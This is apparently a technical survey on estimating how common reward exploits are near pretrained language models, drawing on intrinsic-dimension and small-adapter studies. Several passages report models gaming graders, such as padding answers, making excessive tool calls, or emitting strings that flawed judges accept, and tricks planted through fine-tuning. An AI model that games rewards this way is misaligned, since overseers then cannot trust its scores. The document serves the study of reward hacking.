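# Measuring Reward Exploits by Dense Sampling Around Pretrained Language Models

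## What exploit volume means and why the starting point matters

Exploit volume is the probability that a random change to a language model's weights yields a model that scores high on a task while failing at what the task's designer wanted. To measure it, one samples many such changes around a model that is about to be trained, runs each altered model on the task, and counts the fraction that score high but fail in this way. The idea draws on two older lines of work. The first found that fine-tuning a large model often succeeds even when the weights can change in only a few directions, which leaves far less space to sample. The second is a debate, now some years old, over whether the size of different regions of weight space explains which networks training produces.

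### Weights, scores and exploits

A language model continues text one token (a word piece) at a time. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine how likely each continuation is. Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them for a narrower purpose. In one kind of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from a scored task, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

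For maths, the scoring program can be very short. It usually extracts the final answer and compares it with the true value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method "simple but brittle" because a correct solution in an unexpected format may fail. One possible fix is to accept any response that contains the right number, but then a model asked for 17 × 24 could pass either by writing "408" or by listing every number from 1 to 1,000.

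The lenient grader's score is the *proxy reward*, the score used for training or selection, which may differ from what the designer wants. A stricter check, such as one that requires a single final number, can serve as the *intended criterion*, as long as nobody selects on it. An *exploit* is a setting of the weights that scores high on the proxy reward but fails the intended criterion. Both are judged on the model's average over many problems, so one list of numbers that happens to pass the lenient grader doesn't make the model an exploit.

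Listing several answers raises the reward because only one of them has to be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that if a question has one right answer and the model may offer K candidates, a reward for including the right one equals pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. A model that is right one time in five would be right at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time.

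Something close to this happens in real training. In preliminary runs for *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models to use search, a reward for matching the correct answer led the model to write excessively long answers, which were more likely to contain the correct one. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports a cruder case from chemistry, in which a reward for recall alone, with no penalty for unnecessary tool calls, led to 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 would have been enough. In 97% of episodes, the model ran out of calls before answering.

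*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of a learned reward model to fool as an advantage of automatic checking. The one remaining failure it names is that answers can pass the check without being correct. These wrong answers can far outnumber the correct ones. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model must turn six digits into a string of twelve, each a 1 or a 2, but the checker looks only at the last pair. Of the 4,096 possible strings, 1,024 end in the right pair, and 1,023 of those are wrong. All 1,024 receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the correct one.

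Detecting the difference requires the second check. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to grade answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint of a training run, and the hacking showed up as a gap between GPT-4o's grades and the training reward. GPT-4o can also make mistakes, and any count of exploits is affected by errors in whatever stands in for the designer's wishes.

### Why volume needs a distribution

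We can count twelve-digit strings, but weights are real numbers with infinitely many settings, so the fraction of the space that consists of exploits is undefined until we specify how much each region contributes.

Ordinary geometric volume doesn't work as a measure here because it can be infinite. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, study small image classifiers in which one can multiply all the weights of a layer by the same positive number without changing any classification. A region of weight space where every network classifies the training images correctly can therefore be stretched outward forever, so its volume is infinite. The part of that region where networks do badly on new images has infinite volume for the same reason, so the ratio of the two is undefined. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling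 a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found a simpler case in a digit classifier. Several pixel positions played no part in their validation images, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the results on those images.

The remedy is to name a probability distribution over weight changes and let volume mean probability under it. Write θ₀ for the *anchor*, the weight vector at the centre of the neighbourhood, and δ for a change drawn from the *reference distribution* μ. Let R be a model's average proxy reward and C its average on the intended criterion, with cutoffs r and c for what counts as high and as passing. Then

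exploit volume = P( R(θ₀ + δ) ≥ r and C(θ₀ + δ) < c )

exploit share = P( C(θ₀ + δ) < c, given that R(θ₀ + δ) ≥ r )

The exploit share is the exploit volume divided by the volume of everything that scores high. In a hypothetical example, if 200 of 100,000 draws pass the lenient grader's bar and 150 of those are list-writers, the estimated exploit volume is 0.15% and the exploit share is 75%. The volume determines how many draws it takes to see an exploit. The share is closer to what a designer worries about, because selection on the proxy reward discards the low scorers.

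Both numbers depend on μ as well as on the model. Suppose a single number δ determines the model's behavior. The model solves the problems when δ is between 1 and 2, lists numbers when δ is above 2, and does neither well when δ is below 1. If δ is drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, the exploit volume is about 17% and the share is 50%. If δ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the volume falls to 2.3% and the share to 14%. The model and the grader are the same in both cases, and neither pair of figures is the true one. A reported exploit volume therefore can't be interpreted without its distribution, and changing r or c also changes the volume.

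Research on generalization has studied the same ratio under another name. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, proposed what is now called the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among networks that fit their training data, those that also do well on new data fill much more of weight space, and that trained networks generalize because of this more than because of any special property of gradient descent. If training accuracy corresponds to the proxy reward and test accuracy to the intended criterion, then exploits correspond to networks that fit the training data but fail to generalize. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) studies the volume of these "bad" networks relative to that of all fitting networks, and gives conditions under which this ratio is probably small.

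The parallel is useful for borrowing methods but a poor basis for borrowing conclusions, because test examples are normally new examples judged by the same criterion as the training data. The lenient grader judges the same examples as the designer by a different criterion, and adding more training problems would not remove that difference.

### Tiny networks, and why language models differ

In a small enough network, one can check every setting of the weights instead of sampling. *Understanding the computational difficulty of a binary-weight perceptron* (2019) did this for small single-layer networks whose weights take only two values, and sped up the work by ordering the settings so that neighbouring ones were nearly identical. Twenty such weights give about a million settings. The smallest network in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) only classifies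 small images, but it has 75,958 such weights. Its number of settings has nearly 23,000 digits, far too many to check one by one.

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) took a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, drew its weights at random up to ten billion times, and counted how often each input-output function came up. Some functions came up very often. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the paper's fitted curve suggests that their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, so ten billion draws are enough to measure only the more common ones.

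Peleg and Hein used the method that Chiang et al. call Guess and Check, which draws random weights, keeps the network if it gets every training example right, and otherwise draws again. The fraction of networks kept estimates the volume of perfectly fitting networks. The number of draws needed rises exponentially with the number of examples, so they could only use the method for two-way classification with a handful of images. A random rule that sorts 16 images into two classes has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting them all right. If it instead had to choose each of 16 one-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance would be about 1 in 10⁷⁵.

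Unlike random rules, real networks are biased towards simple functions, which helps Guess and Check when the target is simple, but not nearly enough for language. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a near-copy of Pythia 31M, a very small trained model, from its own starting distribution is one in a number with 360 million zeros. Competent models of every kind must be more common than near-copies of one particular model. Still, *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reports that random guessing on models without pretraining left accuracy near zero at every size.

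Even with an unlimited budget, a second problem would remain. A random network that satisfied the lenient grader might do so by emitting digits endlessly, whatever the prompt. This counts as an exploit under the definition, but fine-tuning is unlikely to reach it because fine-tuning doesn't start from a random network.

### What a pretrained anchor changes

A reference distribution centred on a pretrained checkpoint starts from a model that is already competent. The model can read the problem, work with numbers, and write either a solution or a list. Models sampled near it can differ in ways that affect their grades, whereas models sampled around random weights mostly produce different kinds of meaningless output. Gan and Isola found that random changes to large pretrained models quite often improve task scores, which makes sampling worth considering.

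The checkpoint is also where training starts. The standard objective, as given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, combines the reward with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting checkpoint. The penalty applies to the model's outputs and only indirectly to its weights, and some training recipes drop it.

Finally, an exploit may be only a small change away from what the model already does. A model that can already write lists needs no new skill to list numbers in response to a maths problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows how much this can depend on the exact starting point. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, with other language models as judges. The judges had known flaws, and some accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 sampled responses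 fell into any of the 14 families of tricks under study. In the control runs, which did not change how rare the tricks were at the start, no trick took hold within 300 training steps.

The researchers next added a short round of fine-tuning before the training to plant the tricks. Each trick replaced 0.3% to 4% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, and the 14 together made up about a quarter. With the hard problems and the same kind of training as before, a trick now took hold in 12 of 21 runs. Which trick came first depended on both the model and the judge. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first trick in 6 of the 12 runs, and multiplying that rate by how often the starting model produced each trick identified it in all 12.

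After a short round of extra fine-tuning on data full of tricks, the model began exploiting flaws that had been harmless, even though the judges stayed the same. An exploit volume measured around a different checkpoint of the same model could miss this entirely. The evidence is indirect, though, because Lyu and colleagues measured how often one model writes a trick, whereas exploit volume measures how many nearby models write it habitually. The two may not rise and fall together. In several runs, a second trick that was more acceptable to the judge later displaced the first, and measurements at the start did not predict this. Sampling around the anchor may also fail to predict the late stages of a long run.

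### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose the weights can move only within a *subspace*, a small set of directions through the anchor, so that samples can fill it densely. Three claims about such a subspace are easy to confuse.

The *existence* claim is that a subspace contains a solution somewhere, and one successful training run proves it. Gan and Isola cite work in which fine-tuning succeeds inside a small random subspace, and a more recent result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to just 13 parameters. Neither result shows how much of the subspace consists of good solutions. In a plane, for example, the good settings might form a curve. Gradient descent might reach that curve every time, even though random draws from any smooth distribution would hit it with probability zero. The existence of a good solution also doesn't imply that the same subspace contains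 an exploit, or vice versa.

The *abundance* claim is that solutions are common near the pretrained weights, and it requires a probability under a named distribution. Gan and Isola's solution density is one such probability, the chance that a random weight change raises a task score by at least a given margin. It counts high scores regardless of how the model got them. Under the lenient grader, a high solution density could therefore mean that the neighbourhood is full of models that solve the problems or full of models that write lists, and only the intended criterion can distinguish the two.

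The *proportionality* claim is that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume. Without it, we can't use an exploit share of 75% among random draws to predict what training will do. Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assume a version of this claim, in which gradient descent samples close to uniformly from the region of parameters that fit the training data perfectly. Scherlis and Belrose think the strict form is probably false for real networks. They defend a looser one, in which proportionality holds between whole regions but may fail inside them.

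In small networks, gradient descent can favor different solutions from random sampling. Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 networks trained by gradient descent with 2,000 found by Guess and Check, which draws weights at random and keeps those that fit the training data. All the networks classified the same 16 training images perfectly, but average accuracy on test images was about 83% for Guess and Check and 96.3% for gradient descent with sensible starting weights. Gradient descent was evidently finding solutions that random draws seldom hit. Pakman and colleagues, using up to 600 training images, found that this advantage generally shrinks as the data grow, so the difference may matter less at scale. However, their networks had two-valued weights and random starting points, which makes them very different from a pretrained language model.

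Lyu and colleagues' runs show the same kind of gap in reward hacking. On hard problems, tricks spread once the starting model's expected number of rewarded uses reached about two per training step, but on easy problems even tricks with more than nine expected uses per step failed to spread. The training method scores each answer against others for the same problem, so when most answers already pass, an accepted trick gains little advantage over them.

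## How many dimensions fine-tuning needs

The evidence that small subspaces contain good solutions comes mostly from measurements of *intrinsic dimension*, the smallest number of directions in which training can reach a set fraction (usually 90%) of full fine-tuning performance. For models with hundreds of millions of weights, it is only a few hundred on some language tasks. A low intrinsic dimension supports the claim that a small subspace contains good solutions, but not that they are common enough for dense sampling to find them.

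### The procedure

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the idea with a toy problem. A vector of 1,000 numbers must meet ten conditions: the first hundred numbers sum to 1, the second hundred sum to 2, and so on. From any solution, one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition, so the solutions form a flat set of 990 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is what remains:

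D = d_int + s

Here D is the number of weights and s is the dimension of the solution set. In the toy problem, D is 1,000 and s is 990, so the intrinsic dimension is 10, the same as the number of conditions.

Nobody can work out s by algebra for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension by training. Applied to a pretrained model, the procedure is:

1. Fix the anchor θ₀ and fine-tune all the weights once to get a baseline.
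2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and freeze it.
3. Write the weights as θ = θ₀ + Pz, where z is a list of d numbers. Set z to zero, so that training starts exactly at the anchor.
4. Train only z.
5. Raise d and repeat until performance reaches 90% of the baseline.

On the toy problem, training first succeeded at d = 10, as the algebra predicts.

Li and colleagues chose the 90% bar for practical reasons. When they required a full match with the baseline, the measured dimension varied widely and sometimes came close to D. With the 90% bar, a digit classifier with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions. Across 20 such classifiers of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied 24-fold but the intrinsic dimension only 1.33-fold, so nearly every added weight enlarged the solution set. The task affected the dimension far more than the network's size did. When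 the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so that a network could only memorize them, the dimension rose to 190,000. For tasks with a reward, they measured 4 dimensions for balancing a pole, 700 for making a simulated humanoid walk and 6,000 for playing the video game Pong from the screen image.

### Pretrained language models

Li and colleagues started from random weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, put a pretrained model at the anchor instead. They first had to deal with the size of P. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, a matrix with 1,000 columns would take up 1.42 terabytes. They used the Fastfood transform, which replaces the matrix with a product of simple ones:

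M = HGΠHB

B flips signs at random, Π shuffles the coordinates, and G multiplies each coordinate by its own normally distributed random number. H is a Hadamard matrix, a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s that mixes every coordinate with every other. A computer stores only the random signs, the shuffle and the multipliers, because a fast algorithm applies H without writing it out. The amount of computation grows with D log d instead of D times d.

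They also tried a layer-aware variant. In a model with m layers, it spends m of the d trainable numbers on multipliers, one per layer:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ P(z)ᵢ

Here i is the layer, λᵢ is its multiplier, and z now has d − m entries. The multipliers let training concentrate the change in the layers that matter for the task. Because λ multiplies z, the reachable weights no longer form a flat subspace, and sampling λ and z from simple distributions gives a more complicated distribution over weight changes.

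The main experiments used two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, models that learn by filling in missing words. Both tasks were yes-or-no questions. MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same and has about 3,700 training examples, while QQP asks whether two questions mean the same and has about 363,000. For every model and task, Aghajanyan and colleagues ran 100 subspace trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, each with a small search over four learning rates. These were the smallest values of d that reached 90% of full performance:

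| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer-aware | QQP, plain | QQP, layer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

All of these are upper bounds, since a better projection or optimizer might succeed with fewer directions.

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps to see what pretraining contributes. The intrinsic dimension fell throughout, although pretraining used none of the six datasets, and it was higher for harder tasks at every checkpoint. They also measured the intrinsic dimension of MRPC on a wide range of published models. Larger models generally needed fewer directions, and the trend was the same on other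 datasets. The models differed in training method as well as size, so size may not fully explain the trend. Training a series of models that differed only in size would have been too expensive.

If these trends continue, today's much larger models might need to change in very few directions to learn simple tasks. The same may not be true of maths, where a solution can run to hundreds of tokens, whereas judging whether two sentences match takes only a yes or no.

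### Why a random subspace meets the solutions

In three dimensions, a random line almost always crosses a given infinite plane, while two random lines almost always miss each other. More generally, in a D-dimensional space, a random d-dimensional subspace meets a flat s-dimensional solution set when d + s is at least D. A few hundred random directions are therefore enough if the solution set extends in all but about that many dimensions.

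Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) proved that it does for small networks in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They studied a "student" network with one hidden layer that learns to copy a smaller "teacher" network from unlimited data. With 50 inputs, 3 teacher neurons and 100 student neurons, the student has 5,200 weights, and their bounds put the intrinsic dimension between 244 and 253. Adding another student neuron adds 52 weights but raises both bounds by only 1. This closely matches what Li and colleagues saw in their digit classifiers.

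Solution sets can be curved or bounded, however. Araya and colleagues define intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set. By this definition, a flat plane in three-dimensional space has intrinsic dimension 1, but the surface of a ball has 3, because a random line or plane can miss it. For the same reason, every bounded set has the full dimension of the space. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest a looser definition for practical use, which requires only a high probability of meeting the set. They also let the random planes pass through a random point, whereas fine-tuning starts from one fixed anchor.

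Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, worked out how the starting point matters. They trained small image classifiers in random subspaces, with up to ten runs at each d, and found that the chance of reaching a given accuracy jumped sharply from near 0 to near 1 as d passed a threshold. Their explanation depends on how large the good region looks from the start. Replace every good setting with the direction in which it lies, so that the region becomes a patch on a unit sphere around the starting point. Then

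d* = D − w²

where d* is the threshold and w is the patch's *Gaussian width*. To compute w, draw a random vector with independent standard normal entries, measure the patch's extent along it, multiply by the vector's length, and take half of the average over many such vectors. The squared width behaves like a dimension: for a flat s-dimensional set through the starting point it is about s, which gives back the formula of Li and colleagues. Below the threshold, a theorem says that a random subspace will almost certainly miss the region. The matching guarantee of a hit is weaker, since it strictly applies only to the patch with its hollows filled in.

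A region looks larger from nearby. Larsen and colleagues compare the problem to looking into the night sky in a random direction and hoping to see the moon, which gets easier the closer one is to it. For a bowl-shaped loss they derive a rough lower bound on the squared width:

w² ≳ Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

Here rᵢ is how far the good region extends along axis i, and R is the distance from the start to the bottom of the bowl. Suppose there are 1,000 weights, and the region extends 10 units along 990 of the axes but only 0.01 along the other ten. If R is 1, the sum is about 980, so the threshold is at most about 20. If R is 0.5, the threshold is at most about 12.

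Accordingly, the classifiers needed fewer random directions to reach high accuracy after 4, 8 or 16 steps of ordinary training. Pretraining could lower the intrinsic dimension of language tasks in a similar way, by bringing the weights closer to many good regions at once. It could also bring them closer to exploits. If a model needs only a slight change to start listing numbers, the region where it does so may cover a wide angle as seen from the anchor, and a random low-dimensional subspace would probably intersect it.

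### Subspaces taken from a training run

Directions chosen using knowledge of the task should do better than random ones. Larsen and colleagues trained their classifiers in full, extracted the main directions along which the weights had moved, and retrained them using only those directions. Between 20 and 60 directions were enough for full accuracy.

Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, did the same with BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base on eight language tasks. They fine-tuned each model normally and saved its weights after every epoch, usually 32 times. For each of the model's 12 main layers, they extracted 32 directions from the saved weights using singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the principal directions in a set of points. They then trained again from the pretrained weights, moving each of these layers only along its own 32 directions.

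RoBERTa averaged 84.4 across the tasks when fine-tuned in these subspaces, compared with 85.4 with full fine-tuning and 71.1 in random subspaces of the same size. Subspaces from one task also generally beat random ones on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues also trained the embedding and classification layers in full, so the total was larger than 32 dimensions per layer.

The 90% bar can also be lenient. In their experiments on MRPC, RoBERTa-Base reached 89.3% with full fine-tuning and 68.4% with its 12 main layers frozen. Ninety percent of 89.3% is 80.4%, just over halfway between the two scores. An intrinsic dimension measured at that bar is therefore the number of directions needed for only part of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

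Another drawback of measuring exploits in a subspace taken from training is that the subspace contains the points the original run passed through, or points very close to them. If that run maximized a proxy reward and ended in an exploit, the subspace contains an exploit by construction. If the run ended in an honest solution, the subspace may contain few exploits even if there are many around the anchor. Random directions are less efficient, but they don't depend on the outcome of one run.

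### Measurements on newer models

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured intrinsic dimension with Gemma-3 models of 1 billion and 4 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues used low-rank adapters of 20 to 30 sizes because random projections are hard to optimize in larger models. They rewrote the training solutions in 14 styles and recorded the smallest adapter that reached the same training accuracy for each style, which was 63.0% for the larger model.

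The larger model needed 1.49 million trainable numbers to learn to write short programs for an interpreter to run, 3.92 million to learn to write explanations of one or two sentences, and 5.2 billion to learn to give the answer with no reasoning. The last figure is larger than the model itself, which is possible because a full-rank adapter can hold more numbers than the matrix it changes. The model and the problems were the same throughout, so intrinsic dimension depends heavily on the form of the answers as well as on the model.

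When Prasad and colleagues replaced half of the short explanations with ones that led to wrong answers, the number of dimensions needed rose from 3.92 million to 2.7 billion. They think this is because wrong reasoning follows no consistent pattern that a small change could capture. An exploit such as listing every number is also wrong, but it applies one simple rule to every problem, so it could well need few dimensions.

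The smallest adapter in the sweep changed two matrices in every attention layer, so a result in the hundreds was impossible. These results therefore don't show that maths needs thousands of times more directions than matching sentences. The 13-parameter result in the previous section suggests that far smaller changes can be enough with a different adapter and training method.

Some recent papers use "intrinsic dimension" to describe a network's activations as it processes text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values between 5 and 38, and *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) covers 58 models. A low value for activations doesn't mean that fine-tuning needs only a few dimensions of weight space.

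### Why reachable solutions can be rare

Suppose every coordinate in a ten-dimensional subspace runs from 0 to 1, and the good settings fill a single cube with sides of 0.1. The cube's volume is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, so uniform sampling takes ten billion draws on average to hit it once. At one model per second, that would take about 317 years.

An optimizer can be much faster than independent random sampling if the score improves whenever a coordinate moves towards the cube. It can try ten evenly spaced values for the first coordinate, keep the best, and move on to the second. After 100 evaluations it is inside the cube. It is faster because it uses earlier scores to choose which points to try next.

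If the cube were instead a slab 0.1 wide in one coordinate and unrestricted in the other nine, its volume would be 10%, so one draw in ten would succeed. Training works in both cases, so finding that ten dimensions are enough doesn't distinguish them. Trying smaller subspaces would help, because a random line crosses the slab far more often than the cube. But even knowing the exact intrinsic dimension wouldn't tell us how wide the good region is.

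The intrinsic dimension of 207 for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC is consistent with very different success rates for random draws. If, for illustration, each of the 207 coordinates must independently fall within an acceptable range, a 99% chance of success on each coordinate means about 12% of draws succeed overall. With a 90% chance on each, about one draw in three billion succeeds, and with a 50% chance, about one in 10⁶².

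The smallest subspace in which training succeeds may also be an especially poor place to sample. In the toy problem with ten conditions, a random ten-dimensional subspace meets the solution set at exactly one point, which may be far from the anchor. A 15-dimensional subspace meets it in a five-dimensional set, which usually comes closer to the anchor. But the extra dimensions also make the subspace harder to cover with samples.

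Intrinsic dimension and volume can rank two sets in opposite orders. Under the strict definition of Araya and colleagues, a plane in three-dimensional space has intrinsic dimension 1 and a solid ball has 3, so the plane is easier to find with a random subspace. But if we draw points from a standard normal distribution, about 20% land in a ball of radius 1 around its centre, and none land exactly on the plane. Li and colleagues similarly caution in a footnote that they estimated the dimension of the solution set, not its volume.

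With a proxy reward, intrinsic dimension can also fail to show whether training found an honest solution or an exploit. The high-scoring settings include both, and Araya and colleagues prove that enlarging a set never raises its intrinsic dimension. The dimension for the proxy reward therefore can't exceed the dimension for honest solutions alone, but it can be much lower. Suppose exploits become reachable at 20 dimensions and honest solutions only at 200. Training in a 50-dimensional subspace would reach the reward bar, but every successful run might produce a list-writer. Samples from that subspace could then show an exploit share near 100%, even if full fine-tuning would find honest solutions.

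To detect this, an experimenter can grade the trained model at each d on the intended criterion and report that score beside the reward. The studies above measured task performance without separating honest solutions from exploits, so they give no intrinsic dimension for exploits.

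## Choosing an adapter small enough to sample

An *adapter* is a small set of trainable numbers that changes a frozen model's computation. The low-rank adapters that Prasad and colleagues fitted to grade-school maths had millions of numbers, far too many for dense sampling. A newer design uses only 13 numbers and comes close to full fine-tuning on the same kind of problem. Thirteen dimensions are few enough to consider sampling, but an adapter that small may have no setting that produces a given exploit. In that case, a count of zero would reflect the adapter's limits and wouldn't show that the exploit is absent from the model's neighbourhood.

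### From millions of numbers to one

A typical language model is a stack of blocks, each with seven large weight matrices. Four belong to attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and three belong to a part that processes each position separately. Take one such matrix W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

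W′ = W + AB

A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can act on. LoRA trains r(d + k) numbers per matrix, so even at rank 1 its size grows with the width of the model. Qwen2.5-7B, with about 7.6 billion weights, has 28 blocks with seven of these matrices each, or 196 in total. A rank-1 LoRA on all of them has about 2.5 million numbers, and a rank-8 LoRA has about 20 million.

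Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, removed the dependence on width. They wanted to save storage, since a service with a million personalized models has to keep a million adapters. Their method starts from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits the matrix into separate channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. It freezes the r strongest channels and trains only a small r × r matrix R that recombines them:

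W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

U and V hold the directions of the chosen channels, and Σ holds their strengths. R has r² entries regardless of the model's width. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gives 12,544 numbers in total at rank 8 and 196 at rank 1, where each matrix has one.

The case for using the strongest channels assumes that the gradients of fine-tuning resemble those of pretraining. Bałazy and colleagues prove that the best directions to freeze are the top singular directions of the average fine-tuning gradient, which is the direction in which training pushes the matrix. They don't know that average in advance, so they use the top singular directions of W instead, arguing that pretraining built W by adding up similar gradients. Their tests only partly support this. Singular directions beat random ones on several tasks close to language modelling, but made little difference on SST-2, which involves classifying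 sentences as positive or negative. An exploit that required a change unlike anything in pretraining could fall entirely outside the frozen directions.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went below one number per matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Training changes only the u weights v₁ to vᵤ, and several matrices can share them. If all 196 matrices share them, the adapter has u trained weights in total, which can be as few as 1. If u is 1 and each group of up to 16 matrices shares one weight, the total is 13.

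| Adapter | Change to W | Trainable numbers per matrix | Smallest total for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | AB | r(d + k) | about 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS | UΣRVᵀ | r² | 196 |
| TinyLoRA | UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ | u, or fewer with sharing | 1 |

TinyLoRA also has a simpler geometry than LoRA. Its weight change is linear in v, so the weights it can reach form a flat subspace through the anchor, like the random subspaces of Li and colleagues. In LoRA, doubling A and halving B leaves the model unchanged, so a simple distribution over A and B becomes a distorted one over weight changes.

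An adapter can have more trainable parameters than dimensions. Morris and colleagues got their best results with a frozen rank of 2, which gives R only four entries. A fifth random matrix would therefore add a parameter to train without adding a new direction in which R can change.

### Thirteen numbers on grade-school maths

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that favours answers scoring above the average for the same problem. The model wrote four answers per problem, and an answer earned a reward only if it matched the correct one exactly. Training made three passes through the problems, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. For every adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaging over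 three random seeds.

The untrained model solved 76% of the test problems. Training a single number added about 4 percentage points. Training 13 numbers raised the score to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%, a gain about 95% as large as that from full fine-tuning. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes when stored at 16 bits each.

Supervised training on written solutions did much worse with the same adapters, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. It needed at least a million to work well. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training pushes the model to reproduce every token of the written solutions, including wording that is irrelevant to getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is the reward, which is at most four bits per problem for four answers graded right or wrong.

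GRPO found a setting in the 13-dimensional space that solves 91% of the problems, while supervised training in the same space ended at 83%. A training run that fails to produce a behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the adapter can't produce it.

### Harder problems, other models and a moving baseline

In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder problems, following the settings of an earlier project called SimpleRL. They scored each model on six maths tests, which include GSM8K, a set of 500 competition problems (MATH500) and a 2024 olympiad qualifier (AIME24). The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent, were:

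| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All weights | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training thirteen numbers recovered about two thirds of the average improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovered 87%. Small differences between rows mean little, since AIME24 has only 30 problems. The top and bottom rows also come from SimpleRL's report, not new runs.

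The same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K here and 76% in the first setup. The weights are identical, so the difference must come from how the two setups prompt the model, sample its answers or grade them. That 12-point difference is nearly as large as the 15 points gained by training 13 numbers in the first setup. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 74% on GSM8K in tests under the first kind of setup, even after training about 100 numbers. This is below the 76.0% that the table for the second setup lists for the untrained model.

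Much of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from answering in a format the grader can read. Morris and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the model already has the knowledge and only needs to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. The harder tests are some evidence that training changes more than format and style, since MATH500 rose by 10 points from the higher baseline. But those baselines came from another project's evaluation, and longer answers can help on hard problems too.

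Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their full fine-tuning performance, which agrees with what Aghajanyan and colleagues saw in much smaller models. On the six tests, training 13 numbers recovered 66% of the possible improvement in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, while training 16 recovered only about 29% in the 3-billion-weight one. Morris and colleagues speculate that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of numbers for many tasks, though they tested nothing near that size.

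Meta's Llama models improved less with small adapters. On GSM8K, Llama reached 85% with about 500 trained numbers and hardly improved with fewer than five. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many numbers for the same performance. Morris and colleagues say that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, or that a difference in the models' designs may explain the gap. Either way, an experimenter who samples 13 dimensions around Qwen might need 130 around Llama for a comparable range of behaviour.

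### One constant vector per layer

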